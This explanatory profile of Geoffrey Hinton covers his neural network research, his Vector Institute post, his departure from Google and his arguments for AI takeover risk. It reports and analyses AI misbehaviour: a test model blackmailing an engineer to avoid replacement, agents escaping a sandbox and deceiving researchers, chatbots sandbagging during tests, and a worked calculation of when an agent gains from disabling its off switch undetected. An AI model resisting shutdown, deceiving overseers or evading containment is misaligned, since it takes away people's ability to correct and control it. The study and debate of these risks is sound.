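# Geoffrey Hinton: his role at the Vector Institute and his public warnings about AI

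## Who is Geoffrey Hinton, and why did he leave Google?

Geoffrey Hinton, born in London in 1947, is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist. He is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and has spent most of his career on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image generators. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In May 2023 he announced that he had left Google after ten years. Since then the public has known him mainly for his warnings about AI, including his estimate of a 10–20% chance that it wipes out humanity.

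Hinton came to AI through psychology. In a Guardian interview that Technology Times reposted, he said he had spent fifty years building computer models that learn a little like the brain does, hoping to understand the brain better, and that useful technology was a by-product.

### Neural networks, weights and backpropagation

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight, and what the network has learned is held in these weights. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total, and passes the output to the next layer of units. In a network that labels photographs, the first layer takes in the brightness of the pixels and the last produces a score for each possible label.

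Programmers start training with random weights instead of choosing them, so the network's first answers are useless. Backpropagation is the standard method of improving the weights. It measures the error in the output, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a small change in each weight would reduce that error. The training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with the next example, often many millions of times.

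A chain of two weights, 0.5 and 2, is enough to show the calculation. Given an input of 1, it produces 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the right answer is 2, the output is too low by 1. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by half that amount, because the signal reaching that weight is 0.5. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by twice that amount, because the second weight doubles the signal. The adjustment to the first weight is therefore four times as large. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to 0.7 and 2.05, and the output rises to about 1.44. Real networks apply the same arithmetic to billions of weights at once.

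For much of Hinton's career, neural networks were unfashionable. Most AI researchers favoured symbolic AI, in which computers reason with explicit rules written by people. Hinton's slides from his time at Google, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, describe a sixty-year battle between the two camps. On his account, symbolic AI wiped out the very simple networks of the 1960s, which had only one layer of features. Then, in the 1980s, backpropagation allowed networks to have several layers and learn their own features, which people had previously had to supply. The National Academies' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) recounts that many researchers of the period still thought neural networks were a dead end.

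### The work behind his reputation

Hinton published the best-known demonstration of backpropagation in *Nature* in 1986, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. In one experiment, they trained a network on facts about two invented family trees, such as who was whose aunt. The network received only names and relationships, but some of its internal units came to represent a person's generation or branch of the family. This was an early example of what researchers now call a word embedding, a list of numbers that captures what a word has in common with others. The Vector Institute's profile, *Geoffrey Hinton*, credits him as the first to use backpropagation to learn embeddings.

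Credit for the algorithm is disputed because Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying mathematical method in 1970 and Paul Werbos had proposed using it for neural networks in 1974. Hinton said in 2018 that Rumelhart had the basic idea in their joint work, so Hinton's claim to credit rests mostly on helping to show what networks trained this way could learn.

The Boltzmann machine, which Hinton developed with David Ackley and Terrence Sejnowski and published in 1985, is a different kind of network, and it matters here because of the Nobel Prize. Its units are either on or off. The weights give every possible pattern of on and off units an "energy", which in the simplest case is

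E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, each s is 1 for on and 0 for off, and the sum runs over all connected pairs. The network settles into a given pattern with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where T plays the part of temperature. This is Ludwig Boltzmann's nineteenth-century formula for the states of a physical system, hence the name. Low-energy patterns turn up often and high-energy ones rarely.

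Training makes the patterns the network produces most often resemble the data. The program first sets some units to match a real example and records how often each pair of units is on together. It then lets the network run freely and records the same thing. If a pair is on together more often with real data than without it, the program strengthens the connection; if less often, it weakens it. The procedure is elegant but slow. In the 2000s Hinton and colleagues used a simplified version, with connections only between two layers, to give networks with many layers better starting weights than random ones. That helped revive interest in such networks.

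A competition result in 2012 convinced the rest of the field. Hinton and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network later known as AlexNet in the ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet had about 60 million weights and learned from about 1.2 million labelled images, using two graphics processors made for video games. Allowed five guesses per picture, it missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The gap came largely from applying backpropagation, by then about 25 years old, to a much bigger network with far more data and computing power.

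The Vector Institute (2019) announced on 27 March 2019 that Hinton would share the 2018 Turing Award, worth $1 million, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Both had done major work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Hinton's comment in the announcement was optimistic throughout. He spoke of predicting floods, designing drugs and interpreting medical images, and of making sure that Canadians benefited.

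### The Vector Institute and his post there

By then he had been attached to the Vector Institute for two years. He co-founded Vector, an independent non-profit AI institute in Toronto that is affiliated with the university. It launched on 30 March 2017 because foreign technology companies were hiring away researchers trained at Canadian universities. According to Robinson's *A Revolution in Artificial Intelligence*, it was meant to attract and keep talent, including many doctoral students, and to support AI start-ups. The federal government provided $125 million for Vector and two sister institutes in Montreal and Edmonton to share. Ontario committed $50 million, and more than 30 companies were to contribute up to $80 million between them. Later that year, Ontario promised another $30 million to increase the number of master's graduates in AI, according to the Vector Institute's *Vector’s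 media and brand centre*.

Hinton's post as chief scientific adviser to the Vector Institute was a volunteer position with no decision-making power, according to a CBC News interview from the week of the launch, reposted by Nepalekhabar as *Groundbreaking AI researcher hopes for ‘radically different’ ideas from Toronto lab*. He could suggest where researchers should concentrate their efforts. His suggestions at the time were technical. He wanted radically different kinds of neural network and ways to make networks 1,000 times bigger on existing hardware. One route was to activate only part of a very large network for any given task, as the brain appears to do. While advising the publicly supported institute, Hinton also ran the Toronto AI research group at Google, one of the largest companies in the field.

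Hinton does not run Vector. Glenda Crisp became president and chief executive in April 2025, and Ed Clark chairs the board. Vector's website listed Hinton as Chief Scientific Advisor in November 2025, but that does not prove he still holds the post in late 2026. The institute has grown well beyond its founders. Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* counts 1,488 researchers in its community, including 57 faculty members. Vector's stated vision, leadership in AI that fosters growth and improves Canadians' lives, is still mainly economic. Its work also includes safety, and nine members of the community joined the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. Hinton's title does not make his warnings Vector's policy, and because he has no executive power there, Vector's programme is weak evidence of what he thinks.

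### Leaving Google

Hinton's time at Google began with AlexNet. He, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company, DNNresearch, in 2012, and Google bought it the following year for its research on deep networks, according to the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*. Google paid $44 million, and Hinton joined its staff as part of the deal. He rose to vice-president and engineering fellow but worked part-time and kept his ties to the university.

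Hinton's departure became public on Monday 1 May 2023, when the New York Times published an interview with him by Cade Metz. He had left the week before. He told Metz that it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things, that ordinary people might soon be unable to tell what was true, and that AI might take away more than the drudgery in people's jobs. He also said that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He defended his own part in developing AI with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported the interview under a headline saying that Hinton regretted his life's work.

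Within hours, Hinton objected to the article's implication that he had left Google in order to criticise it. In a Twitter post reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), he attributed that implication to Metz and wrote that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he thought had behaved very responsibly. He had also spoken about risks while still employed there. In a 2021 address to graduates in Mumbai, quoted by CNN, he called autonomous weapons far more immediate and terrifying than robots taking over, which he then considered very distant.

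He gave further reasons over the next few days. "I'm 75, so it's time to retire," he told the BBC in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. He added that he wanted to say some good things about Google and would be more credible if he did not work there. He also told MIT Technology Review, in remarks carried by Fortune (2023), that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, also gives his age and this change of mind as reasons for the resignation.

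These explanations are broadly compatible. Hinton was past the usual retirement age and had become alarmed about AI, and leaving made it easier to talk about. Because he was, by his own account, ready to retire, his resignation was not a great sacrifice and doesn't prove how strongly he held his belief. He and Google seem to have stayed on friendly terms. The Logic (2025) reported that in December 2025 Google agreed to fund half of a $20 million research budget attached to a new University of Toronto chair in Hinton's name.

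On 3 May 2023, the Vector Institute responded that its mission did not contradict Hinton's warnings and that his concerns gave further legitimacy to its work on responsible AI (Vector Institute, 2023). It said that governments should adopt principles to guide the use of AI, and that ignoring the risks and pausing all AI research were both unhelpful.

That last remark was hardly a rebuke to its own adviser in May 2023, although it looks like one. An open letter published in March had asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, which is much narrower than pausing all research. Bengio signed it, but Hinton did not. Hinton told the BBC that he did not think development should stop, because AI would bring more benefits than risks in the shorter term and China would gain a big lead if Americans stopped. He was not entirely consistent, because he had also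 told the New York Times that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. This was a marked change from 2017, when he was asking how to make networks 1,000 times bigger.

The larger difference between Hinton and Vector was that the institute's statement described his concern only as the misuse of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). Misuse was half of what worried him. The other half was that AI might become more intelligent than people and act against their interests without any malicious user. Vector recommended learning to deploy AI responsibly as the best safeguard, but that does not obviously address this second concern.

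### The Nobel Prize and what it honours

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hinton and the American physicist John Hopfield, for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". In 1982 Hopfield had described a network that stores patterns as states of low energy and can recover a whole pattern from a damaged or partial one. Hinton's Boltzmann machine built on that idea by adding randomness and hidden units, which allowed it to learn the characteristic features of a type of data and generate new examples. This work drew on statistical physics, which explains why a computer scientist won a physics prize.

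Developers train modern chatbots with backpropagation, not Boltzmann machines. In his Nobel lecture, Hinton compared Boltzmann machines to an enzyme because they helped the field over a barrier, after which researchers no longer needed them.

Hinton repeated his warnings by telephone at the press conference where the Academy announced the prize. He compared AI's coming influence to that of the Industrial Revolution, except that machines would exceed people in intellectual ability rather than physical strength. He expected better health care and higher productivity, but worried about systems getting out of control. When a journalist asked about regret, he said he felt no guilt and would do the same again in the same circumstances, but feared the overall result might be systems more intelligent than people that eventually take control. His answer is a more exact account of his position than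 the 2023 headlines about him regretting his life's work.

Hinton's short speech at the banquet in Stockholm on 10 December was mostly about the dangers of AI. He began by saying that highly capable AI assistants would be wonderful if people shared the gains equally. He then listed harms he saw as already happening or close at hand: divisive online content, mass surveillance by authoritarian governments, phishing by criminals, new viruses, and weapons that choose their own targets. Last came the longer-term threat from digital beings more intelligent than their makers. He told the guests that nobody knew whether people could stay in control of such beings, and that companies chasing short-term profits would not put safety first. He called for urgent research on how to prevent these beings from wanting control.

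The prize gave these views a much larger audience, but it was not an endorsement of them. The Academy assessed discoveries from the 1980s, whose value had become clear through decades of later work, and not how likely AI is to take over, or when. Hinton's scientific record is good evidence that he understands how neural networks learn, and that he can hold to an unpopular technical judgement and turn out to be right. It is much weaker evidence about how future systems will behave or how governments and companies will respond to them, and he told the BBC that he was an expert on the science and not on policy. Researchers with similar credentials also disagree about the danger. Of the two who shared the Turing Award with him, Bengio has become similarly alarmed, while LeCun has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

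## Why does Hinton think AI could take control from people?

Hinton argues that digital systems may learn better than brains do, and that control will be useful to a capable system whatever its goal, even if it isn't hostile to people. He adds that people may fail to switch off such a system because it could persuade them not to. He fears an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's wishes, whether or not people survive.

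### Why digital intelligence may be better

"Digital intelligence" is Hinton's term for AI whose weights people can copy exactly to other machines. Two computers running the same network with the same weights give the same answers, so the network's knowledge survives the loss of any one machine. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the abstract of a talk at MIT, he calls such a model immortal. A brain's connection strengths work only with its own neurons, so a person's knowledge dies with them unless they have taught it to someone.

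Exact copies can also pool what they learn. Suppose two copies of a network both have a weight of 0.50. One trains on legal documents, and backpropagation indicates that the weight should rise by 0.04. The other trains on medical documents, and backpropagation indicates that the weight should fall by 0.02. The training program averages the two changes and raises the weight by 0.01 in both copies, to 0.51. After it does this for every weight, each copy has learned something from documents it never processed. Thousands of copies can do this at once.

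People have to share knowledge through language, which is much slower than the way neural networks share it. In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), while networks with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits. Even at one bit per weight, one exchange carries as much as ten billion sentences. A person speaking nonstop, at one sentence every five seconds, would need about 1,600 years to say that many.

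This comparison of capacity overstates the difference in useful knowledge. Much of a weight update is redundant, and engineers can often compress it a hundredfold with little loss, which would cut the 1,600 years to 16. A sentence can also achieve more than its 100 bits suggest, because the listener already knows so much. Averaging works only between copies of the same network, so it cannot combine what rival companies' models have learned. Still, the advantage is real, and developers rely on it whenever they train a large model on many machines.

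Digital intelligence is better than the brain at accumulating knowledge, but not obviously better at learning from a few examples. Hinton told Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that the brain has about 100 trillion connections but lives for only about two billion seconds, whereas the biggest language models have about a trillion connections and trillions of training examples. Backpropagation is very good at packing a lot of knowledge into relatively few connections, while the brain has to learn from little experience.

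Hinton expects AI to get around its need for data by generating its own. Game-playing programs already do this by playing against themselves. He thinks language models can do something similar by reasoning from what they already hold to be true, finding contradictions and correcting them. Mathematics suits this approach because a program can check its own conjectures. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, Lichtenberg (2026) described Hinton's delight at an AI proof of one of Paul Erdős's theorems, which used a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply.

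### How he changed his mind

Hinton came to this view while working on analog alternatives to digital computers. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a paper he released in December 2022, he explored whether computers could save energy by giving up the ability to copy a network exactly from one machine to another. Analog hardware represents signals as physical quantities such as voltages and uses little power, but each chip behaves slightly differently. Backpropagation suits this hardware badly because it needs an accurate model of how signals pass through the chip to work out how each weight affects the error. Hinton's alternative runs the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on false data, and adjusts each layer to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false. On the small problems he tried, it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did not generalise quite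 as well.

He called this "mortal computation", because weights that exploit one chip's quirks are no use on another. A new chip can learn only by imitating the old one's outputs. He likened that to education, "a slow and painful process", in a May 2023 lecture abstract published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). After comparing the two kinds of machine, he concluded that digital computation was probably far better at acquiring knowledge. He had previously assumed that making computer models more like the brain would improve them.

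Chatbots had meanwhile become more capable than he expected. Hinton had long treated explaining why a joke is funny as a test of understanding, and Google's language model PaLM could do it. The test is limited, since the web contains plenty of explained jokes, but PaLM's success affected him. He told The New Yorker in November 2023 that he was a latecomer to worrying about AI risk and had very recently concluded that "these digital intelligences might already be as good as us". He changed his mind in early 2023 because of a theoretical comparison and the performance of new chatbots, without having seen an AI system try to take control.

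### From an ordinary goal to control

Hinton thinks AI agents could try to take control from people because of the subgoals they set themselves. Knowing more than people would not by itself give them a reason to. Agents are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions over many steps, and they have to set subgoals that help them reach it. In Hinton's example, someone travelling from Switzerland to North America first has to get to an airport. Some subgoals help with almost any goal, and he told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, that a very general one is to "get more control". Staying switched on is another. Hinton says this would be something the system worked out rather than an instinct.

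Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out a version of it in 2008, before Hinton took an interest, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it.

An agent's incentive to disable its off switch depends partly on how likely people are to catch it. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing a job if it keeps running, but a 20% chance that someone switches it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Disabling the switch unnoticed would raise that to 90%, whether the job is booking flights or curing a disease. If people catch and stop a tampering agent a quarter of the time, its chance falls to 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5%, so it does better to leave the switch alone. If they catch and stop it only a tenth of the time, its chance is 81%, and tampering is again the better plan.

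An agent's incentive to tamper with its off switch therefore grows as it gets better at avoiding detection, which is why Hinton worries more about future systems than present ones. The incentive also depends on the agent having no goal except finishing its task. A system that gave enough weight to letting people stop it would leave the switch alone, however likely it was to avoid detection. The subgoal argument explains why control would be useful to a system, but showing that the system would seek control requires a further claim about what training produces.

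Hinton addressed that further claim with an example in his September 2026 interview with the Atlantic, which Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Someone asks an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent concludes that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one realises that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and that getting rid of them is probably not what they meant.

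This concession is significant because popular accounts of the danger often describe a machine that takes its instructions too literally, and greater intelligence ought to make that mistake less likely. Hinton answers that an AI could understand what people want without wanting it too. A tax lawyer may know exactly what a legislature intended and still look for the loophole. In the same interview, Hinton said that more intelligence might make people safer if an AI's main concern were their well-being, but that at present its main concern is to achieve whatever goal it is given.

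That description is a little too simple, because developers also train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and to give answers that people rate highly. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quoted Hinton as saying in a November 2026 lecture in Toronto that getting a system to produce answers people like does not ensure that it is pursuing the goals they intended. He is right that good answers don't show that a system has the intended goals, but they don't show that its goals are bad either.

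Hinton thinks people could lose control even to an AI that wished them well. He told the Atlantic that a very benevolent superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would push people aside only when that was essential to its task. But he added that it would often take control anyway, because that is how to get things done.

### Why not switch it off?

When asked this question on the American programme 60 Minutes in October 2023, Hinton replied that such systems would be able to manipulate people. They would be very good at it, he said in remarks quoted by Fortune (2024), because they would have learned from all the novels ever written and "all the books by Machiavelli". A superintelligence would not need to control the off switch if it could convince whoever did. Hinton also told Digital Watch's interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, that language models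 were already very good at persuading people to do things.

In the Toronto lecture, Hinton compared people supervising AI to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, except that the difference in intelligence could be much greater. He also said there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. There are more in human institutions, where politicians with no scientific training use laws, budgets and police to control physicists and generals. But these examples are only moderately reassuring, because they involve people of broadly similar ability.

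Persuasion is the least developed step in the argument. A system that could persuade one engineer might still need several people to agree, or face a shutdown procedure that it could not discuss with anyone. Hinton rarely describes how control would pass from people to machines. When Thompson asked him how AI would destroy everyone, he talked mostly about weight sharing. He then suggested that digital intelligences might not need people, though they might need something like people to keep the power stations running. In November 2026 he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that a superintelligence would have many ways to get rid of people. He may be right, since nobody can list the methods of something more intelligent than themselves, but this also makes the claim hard to test.

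Takeover is only one of the dangers Hinton warns about, and unlike misuse, it does not require a person to choose a harmful goal. He told 60 Minutes, as Fortune (2023) reported, that he feared a whole class of people would become unemployed, and that governments should commit to not building battlefield robots. Job losses could happen even if AI did exactly what employers intended. He also treats engineered viruses as a separate danger. One remedy he proposes is that companies that synthesise genetic sequences to order should have to check that they are not making something dangerous. Such checks would do little to stop an AI system from seeking control for its own purposes, although that system might use a virus as a weapon.

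### What recent tests and incidents show

By 2025 Hinton could point to AI behaviour as well as theory. He often cites a test in which a language model threatened to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off. He told Thompson that nobody had trained it to do that. He said it had absorbed a lot of text from the internet and worked out that blackmail was a good way to stay on and achieve its goals.

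The researchers had invented the engineer and the company, and had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. The result shows that a model can form such a plan without anyone teaching it to. It gives little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, and it does not show whether the model had a lasting aim or was imitating the many stories about threatened machines. Hinton's explanation, that the model learned from internet text, is consistent with both possibilities, and blackmail would harm the engineer in either case.

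In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton told the Atlantic that the agents had been instructed to exploit a software flaw, but had also worked together and deceived the researchers about what they did. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue agents talking to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened".

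Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, draws the opposite conclusion. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside leaky and horribly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and that such incidents were totally preventable. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan, who also rejects predictions of doom, discussed what can and cannot be concluded from the incidents.

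LeCun's description is consistent with the subgoal argument, which predicts that an agent will pursue an assigned task by means its makers did not want. The incident is good evidence that deception can arise in this way, but it is not evidence that the agents wanted power beyond the task or could have resisted people determined to stop them. If better containment would have prevented it, as LeCun says, people can still control systems of this kind. Hinton worries that better containment may not be enough for a superintelligence, and that "you don't get a second chance" after a takeover.

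### LeCun's wider objections

LeCun thinks language models are a poor route to superintelligence. He told Thompson in July 2025 that they train mostly on text, lack a model of the world and cannot plan, and that developers would have to design bad intentions into them. Hinton replied that they were improving in all these areas, and that harmful subgoals could arise without anyone designing them. Thompson also raised *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, who found that reasoning models failed as puzzles became harder. Hinton compared the models to a young person who solves easy problems but quickly gives up on very hard ones. He said most people would say that person was not very good at reasoning, rather than unable to reason.

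As of October 2026, LeCun still called AI taking over the world science fiction, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software development, mostly reproduced existing human knowledge. He also said that developers can adjust models to avoid dangerous answers, that progress is gradual, and that with proper standards AI would be safer to develop than jet aircraft.

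The objection about current intelligence is the weakest of these, because Hinton's argument concerns future systems. The exceptions also matter, because an agent needs software skills to break into computers, and the same skills help to build better AI. Gradual progress is a stronger objection, since it would give people time to learn from small failures, but that helps only if small failures reveal what the large ones will be like. Hinton said in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* that chatbots sometimes play dumb during tests to hide how capable they are. If he is right, good test results are less reassuring for AI than for aircraft, because a jet engine behaves the same way whether or not engineers are testing it.

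LeCun also proposes building a different kind of AI that predicts the results of its actions and works within fixed limits. His company, AMI Labs, is developing new systems, so he has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of language models, though he may still be right about them. If his design works, it would show that safe superintelligence is possible, but not that the systems other companies are building now are safe.

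### Does AI understand, and does it have experiences?

Some sceptics think Hinton misunderstands language models. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by statistical pattern with no grasp of meaning. Hinton told Mounk that this describes a much cruder kind of program, which could predict "chips" after "fish and" from a table of common phrases. He argued that a system will be bad at predicting the first word of the answer to an unfamiliar question if it does not understand the question, so training a network to predict the next word very well forces it to understand.

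The family-tree network of 1986 is a small example of this, since learning to complete facts led it to represent generations. But the argument is strongest for a perfect predictor. Real models are imperfect and may get some answers right through shortcuts, so their understanding may be patchy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that serious reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks. Hinton answers that models have become much better at reasoning without such symbols and rules, by writing out intermediate steps in ordinary language and building on them.

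His claims about AI consciousness go further and have less support. "I believe they're already conscious," he told Big Technology in 2026. He pointed out that researchers describe chatbots as "aware" that they are being tested, and said that in everyday speech "aware" means conscious. The argument is weak because people also use "aware" for simple detection, as when they say a phone is aware of its location. As critics replied, a model could recognise a test without feeling anything. The writer Ted Chiang compared believing that a language model is conscious to believing that a very convincing deepfake is real.

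Hinton has a better argument, which he has used in several lectures. In his example, a chatbot has a camera and a robot arm. Someone secretly puts a prism in front of the camera, so the chatbot points to the wrong place when it tries to point at an object. When told about the prism, it says that the object was straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it to one side. Hinton thinks the chatbot would be using those words as people do, to describe what the world would have to be like for its perception to be correct. Anyone who thinks experience involves an inner feeling will object that he has explained how people report experiences but not the experiences themselves.

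After Hinton described AI systems as new beings in 2026, Marcus rejected this way of talking and wrote that researchers were creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg suggested that much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about this, but that does not follow, because weight sharing, subgoals and persuasion do not require experience. Weight sharing does not require understanding either. The subgoal and persuasion steps do require it in a practical sense, because an agent must predict what its actions will do and how people will respond. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without wanting to win in the way a person does, and an agent could disable its off switch without fearing death.

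### "Maternal instincts"

Hinton does not think people will stop developing AI. He told the podcast One Decision that the only hope is to work out how to make a benevolent superintelligence that does not want to get rid of people. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He reasoned that a baby and its mother are the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and that the baby can do this because evolution made the mother care about it. A superintelligence that cared about people in this way might be able to rewrite itself, but he thought it would not want to remove the instinct, because it would not want people to die. By the subgoal argument, a system with good goals would have a reason to keep them.

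Critics objected to the idea itself as well as its practicality. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that it was the wrong way to frame the issue, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton's proposal would limit human agency, because mothers often overrule small children. It might let people survive a superintelligence, but it would not leave them in charge. LeCun was more sympathetic, and called the proposal a simplified version of his own view that engineers should build fixed limits into AI, above all empathy and submission to humans.

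Nobody knows how to do this, as Hinton admitted when he proposed it. Evolution shaped maternal care over millions of years, whereas AI companies, he said in 2026, are competing to make the most intelligent system they can. He expects that competition to produce beings that "aren't nice" to people. His most concrete suggestion is to choose training data more carefully, since no parent would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. Better data might well improve a model's behaviour, but its makers still would not know whether the model cared about people or had only learned to sound as if it did.

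## What do his estimates of 5 to 20 years and 10–20% mean?

In May 2023, Hinton thought AI would take 5 to 20 years to become more intelligent than people. He gives a 10–20% chance of AI taking control or wiping people out. By late 2026 he was also saying that people had only a year or two left to prepare.

News coverage often mixes these up. On 9 September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was a not unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, and that 1% would be silly, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”辛顿* (凤凰网, 2026). Two weeks later the podcaster Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about Hinton's figure. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) described that figure as the chance that AI causes societal collapse, but a society can collapse without AI taking over or everyone dying. On 21 October the headline of *Geoffrey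 Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted Hinton as putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%.

These are his main forecasts in order:

| Date | Event | Period | His confidence | Where he said it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Human-level AI | No sooner than 2070 | No figure | The New Yorker |
| Before 2023, as recalled in May 2023 | AI more intelligent than people | 30 to 50 years or more | No figure | New York Times |
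| March 2023 | General-purpose AI | 20 years or less | "May be" | CBS |
| March 2023 | Extinction | None given | "Not inconceivable" | CBS |
| May 2023 | AI more intelligent than people | 5 to 20 years | "Without much confidence" | Twitter |
| May 2024 | People having to confront AI that is trying to take over | 5 to 20 years | One half | BBC Newsnight |
| June 2024 | "Existential threat" | None given | Over 50% himself; 10–20% allowing for other people's views | METR question session |
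| December 2024 | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | BBC Radio 4 |
| April 2025 | Takeover | None given | 10–20%, a "wild guess" | CBS |
| July 2025 | Extinction | 20 years | About 20%, a gut feeling | Interview transcribed by Digital Watch |
| August 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 5 to 20 years | "A reasonable bet" | CNN |
| September 2026 | Extinction | Possibly 10 years or less | About 10% | BBC Newsnight |
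| October 2026 | Time left to prepare regulation | One or two years | "Perhaps" | Smart Girl Dumb Questions podcast |
| October 2026 | Time left to adapt | "A couple of years" | No figure | The Guardian |
| November 2026 | Extinction | None given | "A significant chance" | Channel 4 News |

The 1% in the October headline doesn't fit his other estimates, but it may be a shortened version of something he often says. In the April 2025 CBS interview, quoted by Fortune, he said the probability of a takeover was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%. The headline alone is a poor reason to think he has become less worried, especially as he told Kennedy a month after it appeared that there was a significant chance of AI exterminating mankind.

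### When AI might overtake people

Hinton changed his forecast most in early 2023. He told CBS that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but he told the New York Times that his earlier estimate was 30 to 50 years or more. By either account, he had cut his estimate by decades within a few months.

He then kept the same range for over two years, so the dates it covered moved later. Counting from May 2023, 5 to 20 years means 2028 to 2043. When he repeated the range to CNN in August 2025, in remarks reposted as funkyweird's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025), it meant 2030 to 2045. This suggests a rough sense of "fairly soon" more than a calculation. Nobody can yet tell whether the forecast is right, because even the earliest of these dates is more than a year away.

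The milestone has also shifted between artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, perhaps because Hinton expects little delay between them. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. In 2025 he told Thompson that his big fear was superintelligence in 2029, the year he associated with a prediction by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but Kurzweil's well-known date of 2029 was for human-level AI.

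By September 2026 Hinton had shortened his estimate to perhaps 10 years or less, telling Newsnight that he used to think 30 to 50 years and then 10 to 20. 凤凰网 presented this as the time until a catastrophe, but he may have meant the time until AI overtakes people, because he has long given 30 to 50 years as his old estimate for that. The difference matters because AI could become more intelligent than people years before it took control, or without ever doing so.

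His deadline for preparing, "a couple of years", is shorter still, but it is not a prediction of when AI will take over. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an account of the October podcast, explains that the deadline of one or two years depends on models continuing to improve quickly and starting to help develop their successors. Hinton told Kennedy that AI was close to being able to build its next version without human help. Governments would need to act before AI development sped up, so a deadline of 2028 for new rules is consistent with superintelligence arriving in the 2030s.

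### Where 10–20% comes from

Hinton's 10–20% estimate is partly a compromise with people who disagree with him. In a question-and-answer session posted in June 2024 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models' abilities and potential dangers, he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He said he didn't usually give that figure because others thought the risk was lower, and that 10–20% took account of the opinions of everyone he knew. Reports that his own figure is above 50% are therefore accurate for 2024, though he may have changed his mind since.

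Lowering it in this way is reasonable, because disagreement from well-informed people is some evidence that you are wrong. Suppose Hinton's own estimate is 50% and three equally knowledgeable colleagues say 1%, 5% and 10%. The average is 16.5%, which is within his range. But the result depends on the method of averaging. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 8% for the same four people. The result depends even more on which colleagues are included. LeCun has put the risk below 0.01%, while some safety researchers think disaster is close to certain.

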